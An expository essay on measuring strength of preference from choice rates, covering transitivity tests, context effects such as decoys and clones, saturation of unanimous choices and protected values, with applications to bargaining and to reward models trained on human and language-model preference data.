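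Testing the strong condition can require a lot of data even when the rates are far from 50 per cent. In the example with rates of 70, 80 and 75 per cent, the condition fails because 75 is lower than 80. Researchers need nearly 400 answers per pair to be reasonably sure that this difference is not due to chance. Few people will answer the same question 400 times, and those who do may start to remember their answers, so researchers often pool the answers of many people.

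### Pooled choices from people with different tastes

Pooling choices across people can make them look intransitive when none of them is. In Condorcet's classic example, a third of a group ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, another third ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two thirds of the group pick *a* over *b*, two thirds pick *b* over *c*, and two thirds pick *c* over *a*. The pooled rates violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although each person has a consistent ranking and always follows it.

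Mixtures of rankings must meet a condition of their own. Any ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "*a* over *b*", "*b* over *c*" and "*c* over *a*", so the shares of people who agree with each statement must add up to between 1 and 2. Condorcet's group meets this condition, with a sum of exactly 2. Rates of 90 per cent for *a* over *b*, 90 per cent for *b* over *c* and 60 per cent for *a* over *c* satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them because the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. Neither condition implies the other, so a researcher who tests only weak transitivity may wrongly reject or wrongly accept transitive preferences.

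Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, used this idea to reanalyse two experiments. In one, which John Clithero published in 2018, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61 per cent. These rates could mean that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. They could also arise in a population where nobody finds any choice difficult, if 58 per cent of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks, 39 per cent put Fruit Snacks first, and 3 per cent put them between the two chocolates.

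In the other experiment, participants chose which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each pair. Si counted how many triples failed each condition. Here the mixture condition also allows individuals to be noisy, as long as each of them satisfies strong transitivity. This doesn't change the limits for three options. The last row gives the failure rates for choice rates drawn at random.

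| Data | Fail strong | Fail moderate | Fail weak | Fail mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks (680 triples) | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Images (22,400 triples) | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Random rates | 75% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

The mixture condition rules out more random data than weak transitivity does, but it fits the real data better. This fit is more impressive for the images than for the snacks, because everyone in the snack experiment answered every pair, so the pooled rates had to meet the mixture condition exactly if each person's answers were transitive. Some of the failures counted for the other conditions are due to chance, because with 31 or 40 answers a rate can easily be off by eight or nine percentage points.

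Clithero's participants also did a separate task, and the results support the explanation that people's tastes differ. They said ten times for each snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the opposite order.

Because people's tastes can differ, pooled data often can't show whether all comparisons are equally easy. The data on rectangles, lotteries and frog calls also meet the mixture condition. But the rectangle comparisons have a correct answer, so a mixture would have to consist of people who consistently misjudge areas in different ways. Differences in difficulty seem to be a simpler explanation for the rectangle data.

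A mixture can also exist within one person. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a model in which an individual draws a complete ranking at random each time she chooses. If Savage's boy wants a bicycle on about half of days and a pony on the rest, he will pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one every day, and either bicycle over the pony about half the time. A rate of 51 per cent therefore needn't mean that he barely cares, since he may have a strong preference every day that changes from one day to the next.

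### Dividing the utility difference by a distance

If difficulty is the explanation, one can add it to the model. In the moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *F*( [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *d*(*x*, *y*) ),

where *F* is an increasing function and *d* is a distance that measures how different the two options are. The larger the distance, the closer the rate is to 50 per cent for the same utility difference. Like distances on a map, *d* must obey the triangle inequality, which says that going from *a* to *c* directly is never longer than going through *b*.

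He and Natenzon proved that choice rates over a finite set of options fit this model if and only if they are moderately transitive. One direction, that the model implies moderate transitivity, is easy to show. The utility difference between *a* and *c* is the sum of the differences for *a*–*b* and *b*–*c*, and the distance is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for *a* and *c* is therefore at least the ratio of the two sums. That ratio lies between the ratios for *a*–*b* and *b*–*c*, so the ratio for *a* and *c* can't be below the smaller of them. Without the triangle inequality, the distance from *a* to *c* could be arbitrarily large, and the model would guarantee only weak transitivity.

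He and Natenzon show that Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model is a special case, and it gives the distance a concrete meaning. Each option is a set of features, and its utility is their total value. The distance between two options is the total value of the features they don't share, and *F*(*z*) is ½ + *z*/2. Suppose the ordinary bicycle has features worth 10 in total, the better one has the same features plus a bell worth 1, and the pony has entirely different features worth 10.5 in total.

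- **Better over ordinary bicycle:** the difference is 1 and the distance is 1, so the rate is 100 per cent.
- **Pony over ordinary bicycle:** the difference is 0.5 and the distance is 20.5, so the rate is 51 per cent.
- **Better bicycle over pony:** the difference is 0.5 and the distance is 21.5, so the rate is again 51 per cent.

The utility differences add up, even though the log-odds do not. Thurstone's normal model can produce similar patterns if the noise on different options is correlated. The distance is then the standard deviation of the difference in noise. For example, if the boy's enthusiasm for cycling varies from day to day, the variation raises or lowers the utilities of both bicycles together and cancels when he compares them.

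He and Natenzon suggest interpreting the whole ratio, utility difference divided by distance, as the strength of preference. This seems wrong for bargaining or adding up welfare. By that measure, the boy's preference for a bell is about 40 times as strong as his preference for the pony over the ordinary bicycle, although the difference in utility is only twice as large. The ratio measures how reliably he chooses, but rules that weigh gains and losses need the numerator, the difference in utility.

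Choice rates alone reveal little about the difference in utility. He and Natenzon show that with a finite set of options, the rates determine the ranking by utility and the order of some of the distances. For the lotteries and frog calls, the order of the distances agrees with the measured attributes, so the distances aren't arbitrary. But in the proof of the theorem, the options have evenly spaced utilities, such as 1, 2, 3, and the distances account for everything else. Any moderately transitive data can therefore be fitted with equal steps in utility between neighbouring options, whatever the person's real preferences are.

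In Ana's bargaining problem, *y* has the larger Nash product if her gain from *y* is more than a third of her gain from *x*. Suppose she picks *x* over *y* 70 per cent of the time, *y* over disagreement 80 per cent and *x* over disagreement 75 per cent. Even if we assume that *F* is logistic, the triangle inequality allows her gain from *y* to be anything from 14 to 59 per cent of her gain from *x*, so either bargain could have the larger Nash product. If *F* is unknown, her gain from *y* could be any fraction of her gain from *x*.

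To recover cardinal utilities, a researcher has to restrict the distances further or use a richer set of options. For example, they might calculate the distance between two lotteries from their prizes and probabilities. The utilities can then be unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as in Debreu's theorem. But the estimated strengths of preference are only as good as the measure of distance, and it is much less obvious how to measure the distance between two holidays or two pieces of advice.

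### Intransitivity in AI preference data

Training data for reward models combine several of these problems. The comparisons come from many annotators, the responses differ in many ways at once, and most pairs appear only once, so the data rarely contain the repeated choices among three responses that these tests need. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that human preferences contain cycles because different attributes dominate in different comparisons, but they give no figures for how often this happens. They also cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to identify which types of annotators a group contains, and that annotators must rank at least three responses.

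*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides more direct evidence about language models' own choices. Chawla et al. asked seven open-weight models to choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They repeated each question with different wordings and in both orders. They measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong transitivity, and compared the shortfall with what chance would produce if each item had a single score and independent noise.

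The shortfall was nearly always larger than chance would explain, and holding the wording and order fixed didn't remove it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Differences between people can't be the cause, because all the answers come from one model.

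Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings, perhaps inherited from the many people who wrote its training text, and switches between them from one answer to the next. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which often predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. Fitting GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the runaway-car task required the equivalent of about four rankings. Fitting human answers to the same task, pooled from an earlier survey, required between two and three.

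The mixture doesn't account for all the failures. Google's Gemma 3 12B violated strong transitivity on every task, but the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on a single ranking for jokes, cities and isotopes. Some pairs may just be harder for the model to compare. Failing the test rules out a single scale with independent noise, but not a single scale combined with a separate measure of distance between the options, as in the moderate utility model.

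A reward model's scores can't show whether annotators' choices violate strong transitivity, because predictions from the Bradley–Terry formula always satisfy it. To check for violations, developers would have to collect repeated judgements of all three pairs among three responses, preferably from the same people, and compare the observed choice rates with the predicted ones.

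## How the other options on offer distort inferred strength

The tests of transitivity look at options two at a time. Shops and ballots usually offer more, and then the inferred gap between two options may depend on what else is there. Luce's model rules this out. In it, the probability of choosing *x* from a set *S* is *v*(*x*) divided by the sum of the *v* numbers of everything in *S*. The probability of choosing *y* has the same sum underneath, so the sum cancels when we divide one by the other:

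*P*(*x* from *S*) / *P*(*y* from *S*) = *v*(*x*) / *v*(*y*).

The right-hand side does not depend on which other options are in the set, so the model satisfies independence from irrelevant alternatives, the condition from which Luce derived his formula. The derivation fixes any option *z* and defines *v*(*x*) as the odds of choosing *x* over *z*, which are the same in every set that contains both. When the condition fails, the utility difference inferred for a pair depends on which other options are offered.

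### The red bus and the blue bus

Debreu objected in 1960 that the condition fails when options resemble each other, and McFadden later supplied the best-known example. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The drivers keep driving and the bus passengers split evenly between the two buses, so the shares are now a half, a quarter and a quarter. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus have risen from 1 to 2, and the log-odds from 0 to 0.69. If the log-odds are read as a difference in utility, the car has gained 0.69 relative to the red bus, though nobody's preferences have changed. Luce's model would have predicted a third for each option, which would require a sixth of all commuters to give up driving when the blue bus was added.

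An error of this size can change a bargain. Suppose Ana chooses among *x*, *y* and the disagreement outcome, and her log-odds relative to disagreement are 2 for *x* and 1 for *y*. If Ben gains 0.4 from *x* and 0.6 from *y*, the Nash products are 0.8 and 0.6, so *x* wins. If the menu instead lists *x* in two versions that differ only in wording, and each gets half of the choices that *x* got, the log-odds for each version fall to 1.31 and its product to 0.52, so *y* wins.

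### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Tversky generalised the bus example in 1972 with his similarity hypothesis, that a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options it resembles. If people are choosing between a cheap, plain restaurant and an expensive, good one, a second expensive, good restaurant will take choices mostly from the first, raising the odds of choosing the cheap restaurant over the first expensive one. An exact copy shifts the log-odds by 0.69, as with the buses, and an equally good but less similar option should shift them by less. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, cite earlier evidence for the effect in both individual and pooled choices, as well as a proof by Luce and Suppes that neither Luce's model nor any random-utility model with independent noise can accommodate it.

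Huber and colleagues found that adding an option can also increase the share of people who choose a similar one. They had 153 business students choose among cars, beers, television sets and three other kinds of product, each with two attributes. In the beer example, one six-pack (the target) was 80 cents cheaper and the other (the competitor) was 20 quality points better. They added a decoy, such as a beer 10 points worse than the target and no cheaper. The decoy was clearly inferior to the target but not to the competitor, which cost more. Hardly anyone chose decoys, but adding them raised the target's share, which is known as the attraction effect. For one of the cars, a decoy raised the share of students who chose it over its competitor from 44 to 66 per cent. The log-odds go from −0.24 to 0.66, so the inferred preference changes direction. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students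 repeated the task two weeks later without decoys. Among them, the target's share was 53 per cent without decoys and 56 per cent with them. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had simply repeated their earlier answers.

The attraction effect violates regularity, a weaker condition than independence. Regularity requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Every random-utility model satisfies it if the new option doesn't change the momentary utilities of the others, because either the new option has the highest utility and is chosen, or the choice stays the same.

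The compromise effect can occur without an inferior option. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) considered a choice between brand B, which is stronger on one attribute, and brand C, which is stronger on another. Adding brand D, which is weaker than C on the first attribute and stronger on the second, makes C the middle option. The similarity hypothesis predicts that C will then lose share relative to B, because D is more similar to C than to B. Simonson predicted that C would gain share relative to B instead, and found that brands did tend to gain share when they became the middle option.

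Simonson attributes both the attraction effect and the compromise effect to people's search for reasons for their choices. Someone who can't tell which attribute matters more can still say that the target plainly beats the decoy, or that the middle brand is a safe choice. Both effects tended to be stronger in people who expected to justify their decisions to others. If such reasons mainly break ties, the distortion should be worst for weak preferences, where an error of 0.9 in the log-odds is also most likely to reverse the inferred order.

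### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reported all three effects within a single perceptual task, which suggested that the effects were a general feature of decisions. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the attraction effect depends on describing every attribute with a number. They failed to replicate the result of Trueblood et al., among others, and ran several experiments that offered the same options in two formats. In one experiment, people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516, with or without a decoy that gave a 23 per cent chance of $507. Some saw the probabilities as numbers and others as shaded areas on a wheel. The last column below gives the change in the target's log-odds against its competitor, calculated from the numbers of people who chose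 each.

| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | With decoy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Numbers | 14% | 28% | +0.87 |
| Gambles, first study | Wheel | 24% | 26% | +0.12 |
| Gambles, second study | Numbers | 21% | 37% | +0.77 |
| Gambles, second study | Wheel | 34% | 35% | +0.03 |
| Televisions | Quality ratings | 33% | 57% | +1.00 |
| Televisions | Photographs | 53% | 35% | −0.73 |

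When the experiment was rerun on about 4,000 web users, the effect of the numerical ratings recurred but the drop for the television photographs did not. Over 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five purely numerical cases, in two of five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers, and in none of the 27 where people saw, tasted or otherwise experienced an attribute. Sometimes the decoy seemed to hurt the target. When people also tasted diluted grape Kool-Aid, 39 per cent chose the normal grape drink, compared with 53 per cent without the diluted one, though this difference could be chance. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce the effect and found a reliable one in 11.

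In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that a decoy will fail when people care much more about something else or don't notice that it is inferior. He argued that well-designed studies often do find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. Strong tastes may explain some of the failures with fruit and jelly beans. His first point fits the gambles less well, because almost nobody who saw the wheels chose the decoy. People evidently noticed that it was worse, but still ignored it when choosing between the other two. Price was also an attribute of the televisions, yet the photographs removed the effect. The scope of the effect was still in doubt when *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) took up the question.

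The likely size of the error therefore depends on the format. If a survey presents options as rows of numbers, the estimated utility difference could be off by nearly one unit of log-odds. When people compare two chatbot answers, they don't see a table of numbers, so large attraction effects would be more surprising. The similarity effect doesn't depend on format in this way, since it arises whenever people regard two options as more or less the same.

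### Repairing the model

Economists have mostly tried to keep one utility per option and change the noise. In the nested logit model, the researcher sorts similar options into groups, called nests, and lets the noise within a nest be correlated. Each nest then counts as a single option with the value *λ* ln(Σ e^(*u*/*λ*)), where the sum runs over its members and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is lower for closer substitutes. If the car and both buses have a utility of 0, the bus nest has a value of *λ* ln 2, and the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^*λ*). With *λ* = 1 this is Luce's one third, and as *λ* approaches 0 it rises to one half. The three utilities stay equal, as they should. But the researcher has to know which options belong together, and this is harder to judge for essays than for buses.

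Mixed logit accounts for similarity between options through differences in people's tastes. Each person follows Luce's model with her own utilities, and the group's choice rates are averages. If half the town strongly prefers cars and half strongly prefers buses, adding a blue bus splits only the second half's choices. The model therefore gives each type of person one utility per option, regardless of which other options are on offer. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with two people and two options, no method can reliably find even the average utility difference, however many choices it has to learn from. A combined choice rate of 75 per cent, for example, fits two people who both have a difference of 1.1, but also fits one person who is almost indifferent and another whose difference is arbitrarily large. More options can make the average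 recoverable, under further assumptions.

Tversky's elimination by aspects, which gave a distance between two options in the moderate utility model, extends to larger sets. The person picks a feature with probability proportional to its value and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose the car's features are worth 10, the buses share features worth 10, and colour is worth nothing. Half the time she picks one of the car's features first and takes the car. Otherwise both buses remain and she takes either. Each feature has the same value in every set, so each option still has one utility.

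All these models satisfy regularity, so none of them can produce the attraction effect. A model can produce it if the option set changes the utilities themselves. Range normalisation, for example, divides each attribute by the spread of its values on offer. In the beer example, the two beers differ by 80 cents in a range of 80 cents and by 20 quality points in a range of 20, so each beer has an advantage of 1 on one attribute. If both attributes matter equally, these advantages cancel. The decoy stretches the range of quality to 30 points, which shrinks the better beer's advantage to two thirds and puts the cheaper beer ahead by a third. Huber and colleagues considered this explanation alongside another, in which extra price levels draw attention to price.

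If range normalisation is right, the utility difference between the two beers depends on the set of options in which they appear. This is a problem for the Nash product, because removing options nobody chose is meant to leave its result unchanged. With range-normalised utilities, removing an extreme proposal that neither party would accept would rescale both parties' gains, attribute by attribute, and might change which bargain has the larger product. One could measure every utility against a fixed standard set, but the measurements would then depend on the choice of that set.

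### Why asking about pairs is not enough

Showing people only two options at a time may not remove the influence of other options, because people remember earlier questions. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who finds a tepid and a warm bucket of water more alike in temperature if she has just felt a hot one. A questionnaire that includes a few extreme options may shrink the differences among the rest in the same way, even if the extreme ones never appear on screen with them.

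Experimenters have also altered how much risk people take in one choice by adding another choice problem to the session, designed to act as a decoy. Questions that don't involve a choice can also have an effect. Frederick and colleagues gave the wheel gambles to 511 picnickers and had half of them estimate the probabilities before choosing and the rest afterwards. The safer gamble got 71 per cent of the choices among those who estimated first and 62 per cent among those who chose first, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds.

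Shuffling the questions for each person makes order effects average out over a group, though not for any one member. It doesn't reduce range effects, because everyone still answers the same questions.

### Duplicated responses in training data

Reward models have a similar problem, because developers fit one set of scores to many pairs at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that, if every pair is compared equally often, the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, much as the Borda count would. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer *x* to *y*, 60 per cent prefer *x* to *z*, and 75 per cent prefer *y* to *z*. The average win rate is 60 per cent for *x* and 57.5 per cent for *y*, so *x* scores higher. Now add a copy of *z*. The average for *x* stays at 60 per cent, but the average for *y* rises to about 63 per cent (from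 win rates of 40, 75 and 75), so *y* now scores higher than *x*.

This can happen because no Bradley–Terry scores fit these rates; the model would require *x* to beat *z* 82 per cent of the time. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, and copies change it by giving some comparisons more weight. If one Bradley–Terry model did describe all the annotators, copies would hardly matter. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulated training. When the data contained two options, RLHF produced a model that nearly always gave the one the majority preferred, but when a third was added, the model nearly always gave the other of the original two. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that selects an option or random mix of options that no rival beats in pairwise votes, chose the majority's preferred option both times.

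Duplicates distort fitted scores more when annotators choose from longer lists. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine in *RLHF and IIA* that 60 per cent of people like one kind of message and 40 per cent like another. When people are offered one message of each kind, 60 per cent choose the popular kind, and its fitted score is 0.41 higher. When they are offered two equivalent messages of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular message gets 30 per cent of the choices and the other gets 40 per cent, so the unpopular kind's fitted score is 0.29 higher.

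Xu and colleagues got the same reversal with a real reward model. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests after training on pairs, but did worse than guessing after training on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4. In those sets, the three GPT-4 answers split the 70 per cent, so each was chosen about 23 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 answer.

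Procaccia and colleagues tried to make the fit insensitive to near-copies, or "approximate clones". They require that, for any tolerance, however small, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no score by more than that tolerance. The standard fit fails this requirement. Their alternative weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie nearer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies divide a region between them instead of counting twice. In a toy example where responses are points in a square, a response at one corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a second response a tenth of a side away brings their combined weight to 0.42, and adding a closer one would change the total less.

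Procaccia and colleagues tried both the standard and weighted fits on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared differently about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score before near-copies were added, and art had the highest afterward. The weighted scores barely changed. The researchers constructed this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas real datasets often use each response only once.

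The weights depend on how close the responses are to each other, which they measured using embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers). The guarantee holds only if annotators value close texts almost equally. Two medical answers that differ in one digit of a dose might count as near-copies, although any doctor would strongly prefer one of them. The weighted score is still an average win rate, taken over an estimate of all possible responses instead of those in the data. This makes the score more stable, but where annotators disagree, the gap between two scores still depends on which other responses the developers count as possible.

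## Near-certain choices and values people refuse to trade

When one option is far better than another, choice rates are so close to 0 or 1 that a larger utility difference barely changes them. This is called saturation. Under the logistic link, doubling a utility difference from 1 to 2 raises the rate of choosing the better option from 73 to 88 per cent, but doubling it from 7 to 14 raises the rate only from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent. Someone who watches a few hundred choices at either of the two larger differences will probably see the better option chosen nearly every time.

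### What unanimous answers can show

The information that one choice gives about the log-odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the choice rate. This is 0.25 at a rate of 50 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent, about 25 times less. At 99 per cent, almost every answer is the same, so distinguishing that rate from 98 or 99.5 per cent depends on counting the rare exceptions. Estimating the log-odds to within about 0.4 takes 100 answers at a rate of 50 per cent, 2,500 at 99 per cent and 25,000 at 99.9 per cent.

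Suppose a person picks the same option a hundred times out of a hundred. This would happen about 5 per cent of the time if her true rate were 97 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, her answers therefore show only that the rate is above about 97 per cent, a log-odds of 3.5. A thousand unanimous answers would raise this lower bound to 5.8, and each further tenfold increase would add 2.3, but no number of unanimous answers would give an upper bound.

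Researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which picks the utility difference that makes the observed answers most probable. If the answers are unanimous, a larger difference always makes them more probable, so the estimate is infinite. To get a finite estimate, researchers add a penalty on large differences or, equivalently, a prior, which is an assumption about how large differences tend to be. The table gives the most probable utility difference under bell-shaped priors centred on zero with different standard deviations.

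| Standard deviation of the prior | After one choice | After 100 unanimous choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The same hundred answers can give an estimate of 3.4 or 7.2, depending on the prior. Suppose that in Ana's bargaining problem, she always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over disagreement. Her gain from *y* could then be almost any fraction of her gain from *x*. If the researcher uses the same prior for both differences, the two estimates will be equal, so her estimated gain from *y* will be half her estimated gain from *x*, and *y* will have the larger Nash product. That result comes from the prior, and Ana's answers are equally consistent with *x* having the larger product.

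Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would pick the better answer nearly 100 per cent of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important.

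Collecting more choices from annotators wouldn't necessarily help. The spelling error is easy to spot because the two answers are otherwise the same, like Savage's two bicycles. Annotators might reject it even more consistently than the medical advice, which some may not recognise as dangerous. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses signals such as response times, which can differ even when the choices are unanimous.

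### Careless answers

Inattention creates the opposite error, making strong preferences look weaker than they are. If a person answers at random 2 per cent of the time, half of those answers go to the worse option, so the choice rate cannot exceed 99 per cent and the log-odds cannot exceed 4.6. A true difference of 2 would look like 1.9, but a difference of 7 would look like 4.5 and a difference of 10 like 4.6.

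One can correct for this by estimating how often people answer at random, but the result is very sensitive to that estimate. Suppose someone picks the worse option 12 times in 1,000. If she never answers at random, the inferred utility difference is 4.4. It is 4.9 if 1 per cent of her answers are random, 6.2 if 2 per cent are, and infinite if 2.4 per cent are, because random answers then account for all 12 of her worse choices.

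Inconsistent answers are common enough for this to matter. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people whether they would start a vaccination programme that saves 1,000 children but kills 100, and what was the largest number of deaths they would accept. On questions of this kind, the two answers contradicted each other 8 per cent of the time, even after the researchers excluded two people who contradicted themselves on more than half of the questions. Some of these people may have been confused rather than inattentive, but a model of their choices would have to allow for either.

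### Preferences with no exchange rate

Some people say that no amount of money could make up for the extinction of a species. If they mean this literally, they have a lexical preference, which means that no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. Likewise, such a person would consider money only when choosing between options that are equally good for the species.

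A finite number of refusals can't distinguish a lexical preference from a very large weight. If Ana refuses every offer up to $10 million to let a species die out, the species may be worth $11 million to her, or a trillion, or more than any sum. Refusing larger offers would raise the lower bound, but a large enough finite weight would still explain her refusals. Accepting a single offer would rule out a lexical preference, unless she accepted by mistake.

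Nash's method of deriving utilities from lotteries rules out lexical preferences. It assumes that if a person prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, some lottery between *a* and *c* is as good to her as *b*. Suppose *a* is the world as it is but with Ana a dollar richer, *b* is the world as it is, and *c* is a world in which humans have died out. The assumption implies that Ana would accept some tiny risk of extinction for a dollar. Whitfill and Slocum make the same assumption, called continuity, in their theory of which model a developer prefers.

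In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They proposed that protected values come from moral rules about actions, so people care about taking part in a transaction and not just about its results. Baron and Leshner report that people who hold a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone's behaviour. These people also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one.

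Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade "sacred values." Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people responded with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on such values, and then tried to cleanse themselves morally. People who react this way may be rejecting the question rather than reporting an extreme exchange rate. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, a person with a sacred value seems to act as if it had infinite utility, but it isn't clear that this idea is coherent.

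The theory that protected values are rules against acting is disputed. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, linked such values to a reluctance to cause harm by acting, even when doing nothing would cause more harm. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found the opposite in environmental scenarios, where people with protected values tended to prefer acting and felt morally obliged to do so. Describing outcomes positively rather than negatively did not affect these people's choices, but it strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values.

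### Do refusals soften under questioning?

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values by asking them to think of exceptions. In one experiment, 63 people said whether any benefit could be great enough to justify each of eight harms, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Some of them then had to imagine such a benefit for four of the harms. Absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent for these four and stayed almost the same for the other four, at 46 and 47 per cent.

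When people who had refused a trade looked for an exception, they found one about two thirds of the time, but gave up only a third of their refusals. Most exceptions involved trading like for like, such as sacrificing one species to save several. These exceptions show that a person will make some trade-offs, but not how much money a species is worth to her.

Baron and Leshner also asked people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes whose protection they had called absolute. In 66 per cent of cases, participants called neither cut immoral. But in 23 per cent of cases they said such conflicts can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent for values they didn't protect.

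Small risks are another test, because any chance of an infinitely bad loss is also infinitely bad. Forty-nine people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that could harm people or wild species. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected when someone said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or unacceptable even then. In those cases, people still approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and 8 per cent of the time when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

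These people may have treated a 1 in 10 million chance as no risk at all, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from 1 to 125 occurrences. People accepted smaller harms more often, and they seemed about equally sensitive to the amount whether or not they had called a value protected.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This seems right for many of their participants, but the experiments were small, the choices were hypothetical, and asking people for exceptions may suggest that they should find some. About a third of the answers also remained absolute after people were asked for exceptions. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a trade-off they find outrageous once someone describes it as routine or tragic. This makes it harder to know which answer to use,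 because people may accept a new description without changing how much they care.

### What a refusal does to a bargain

Suppose Ben owns a forest and could earn $100,000 by selling the timber. Ana wants to buy the forest to preserve it. If both value money at a constant rate, the Nash product is largest at a price halfway between $100,000 and the most Ana would pay. The price is therefore $150,000 if she would pay up to $200,000, and $550,000 if she would pay up to $1 million. If the forest has infinite value to her, the Nash price is all the money she has, because no payment noticeably reduces her gain. Few people who call a forest priceless would expect to pay everything they have for it.

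An infinite value has the opposite effect if Ana owns the forest. No price could make a sale worthwhile for her, so the forest stays. But if she was only refusing to answer and would be content with anything above $60,000, a sale at $80,000 would leave both of them $20,000 better off. A mediator who takes her refusal literally would miss this deal, while one who guesses her price might approve a sale she finds abhorrent.

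If Ana's refusal expresses a rule about her own actions, neither a finite nor an infinite number represents it well. She may refuse to sell the forest but object less strongly if a storm destroys it. One could respect her rule by removing every deal that breaks it before calculating the Nash product. But this would reward people who invent such rules, and Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often use false claims of this kind as a ploy.

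Infinite values are an even bigger problem for a sum of utilities. Baron and Leshner point out that if one person gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If others give infinite value to something that conflicts with the forest, the measurements can't be used to make any decision. The Nash product doesn't depend on Ana's unit, so she can't dominate it by having larger numbers.

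### Adding up small steps

When a person always picks *a* over *d*, a researcher can use chaining, which means looking for intermediate options that the person chooses between less consistently. If she picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *d* 80 per cent of the time each, every step has log-odds of 1.39. The steps add up to 4.2, which implies that she picks *a* over *d* 98.5 per cent of the time.

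Chaining can greatly reduce the number of choices needed. If the true difference between two options is 10, a person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. If that difference is split into ten steps of 1 each, a hundred answers per step are enough to estimate the total to within about 1.4. The choice of link function also matters less when the choice probabilities are moderate, as they are at each step.

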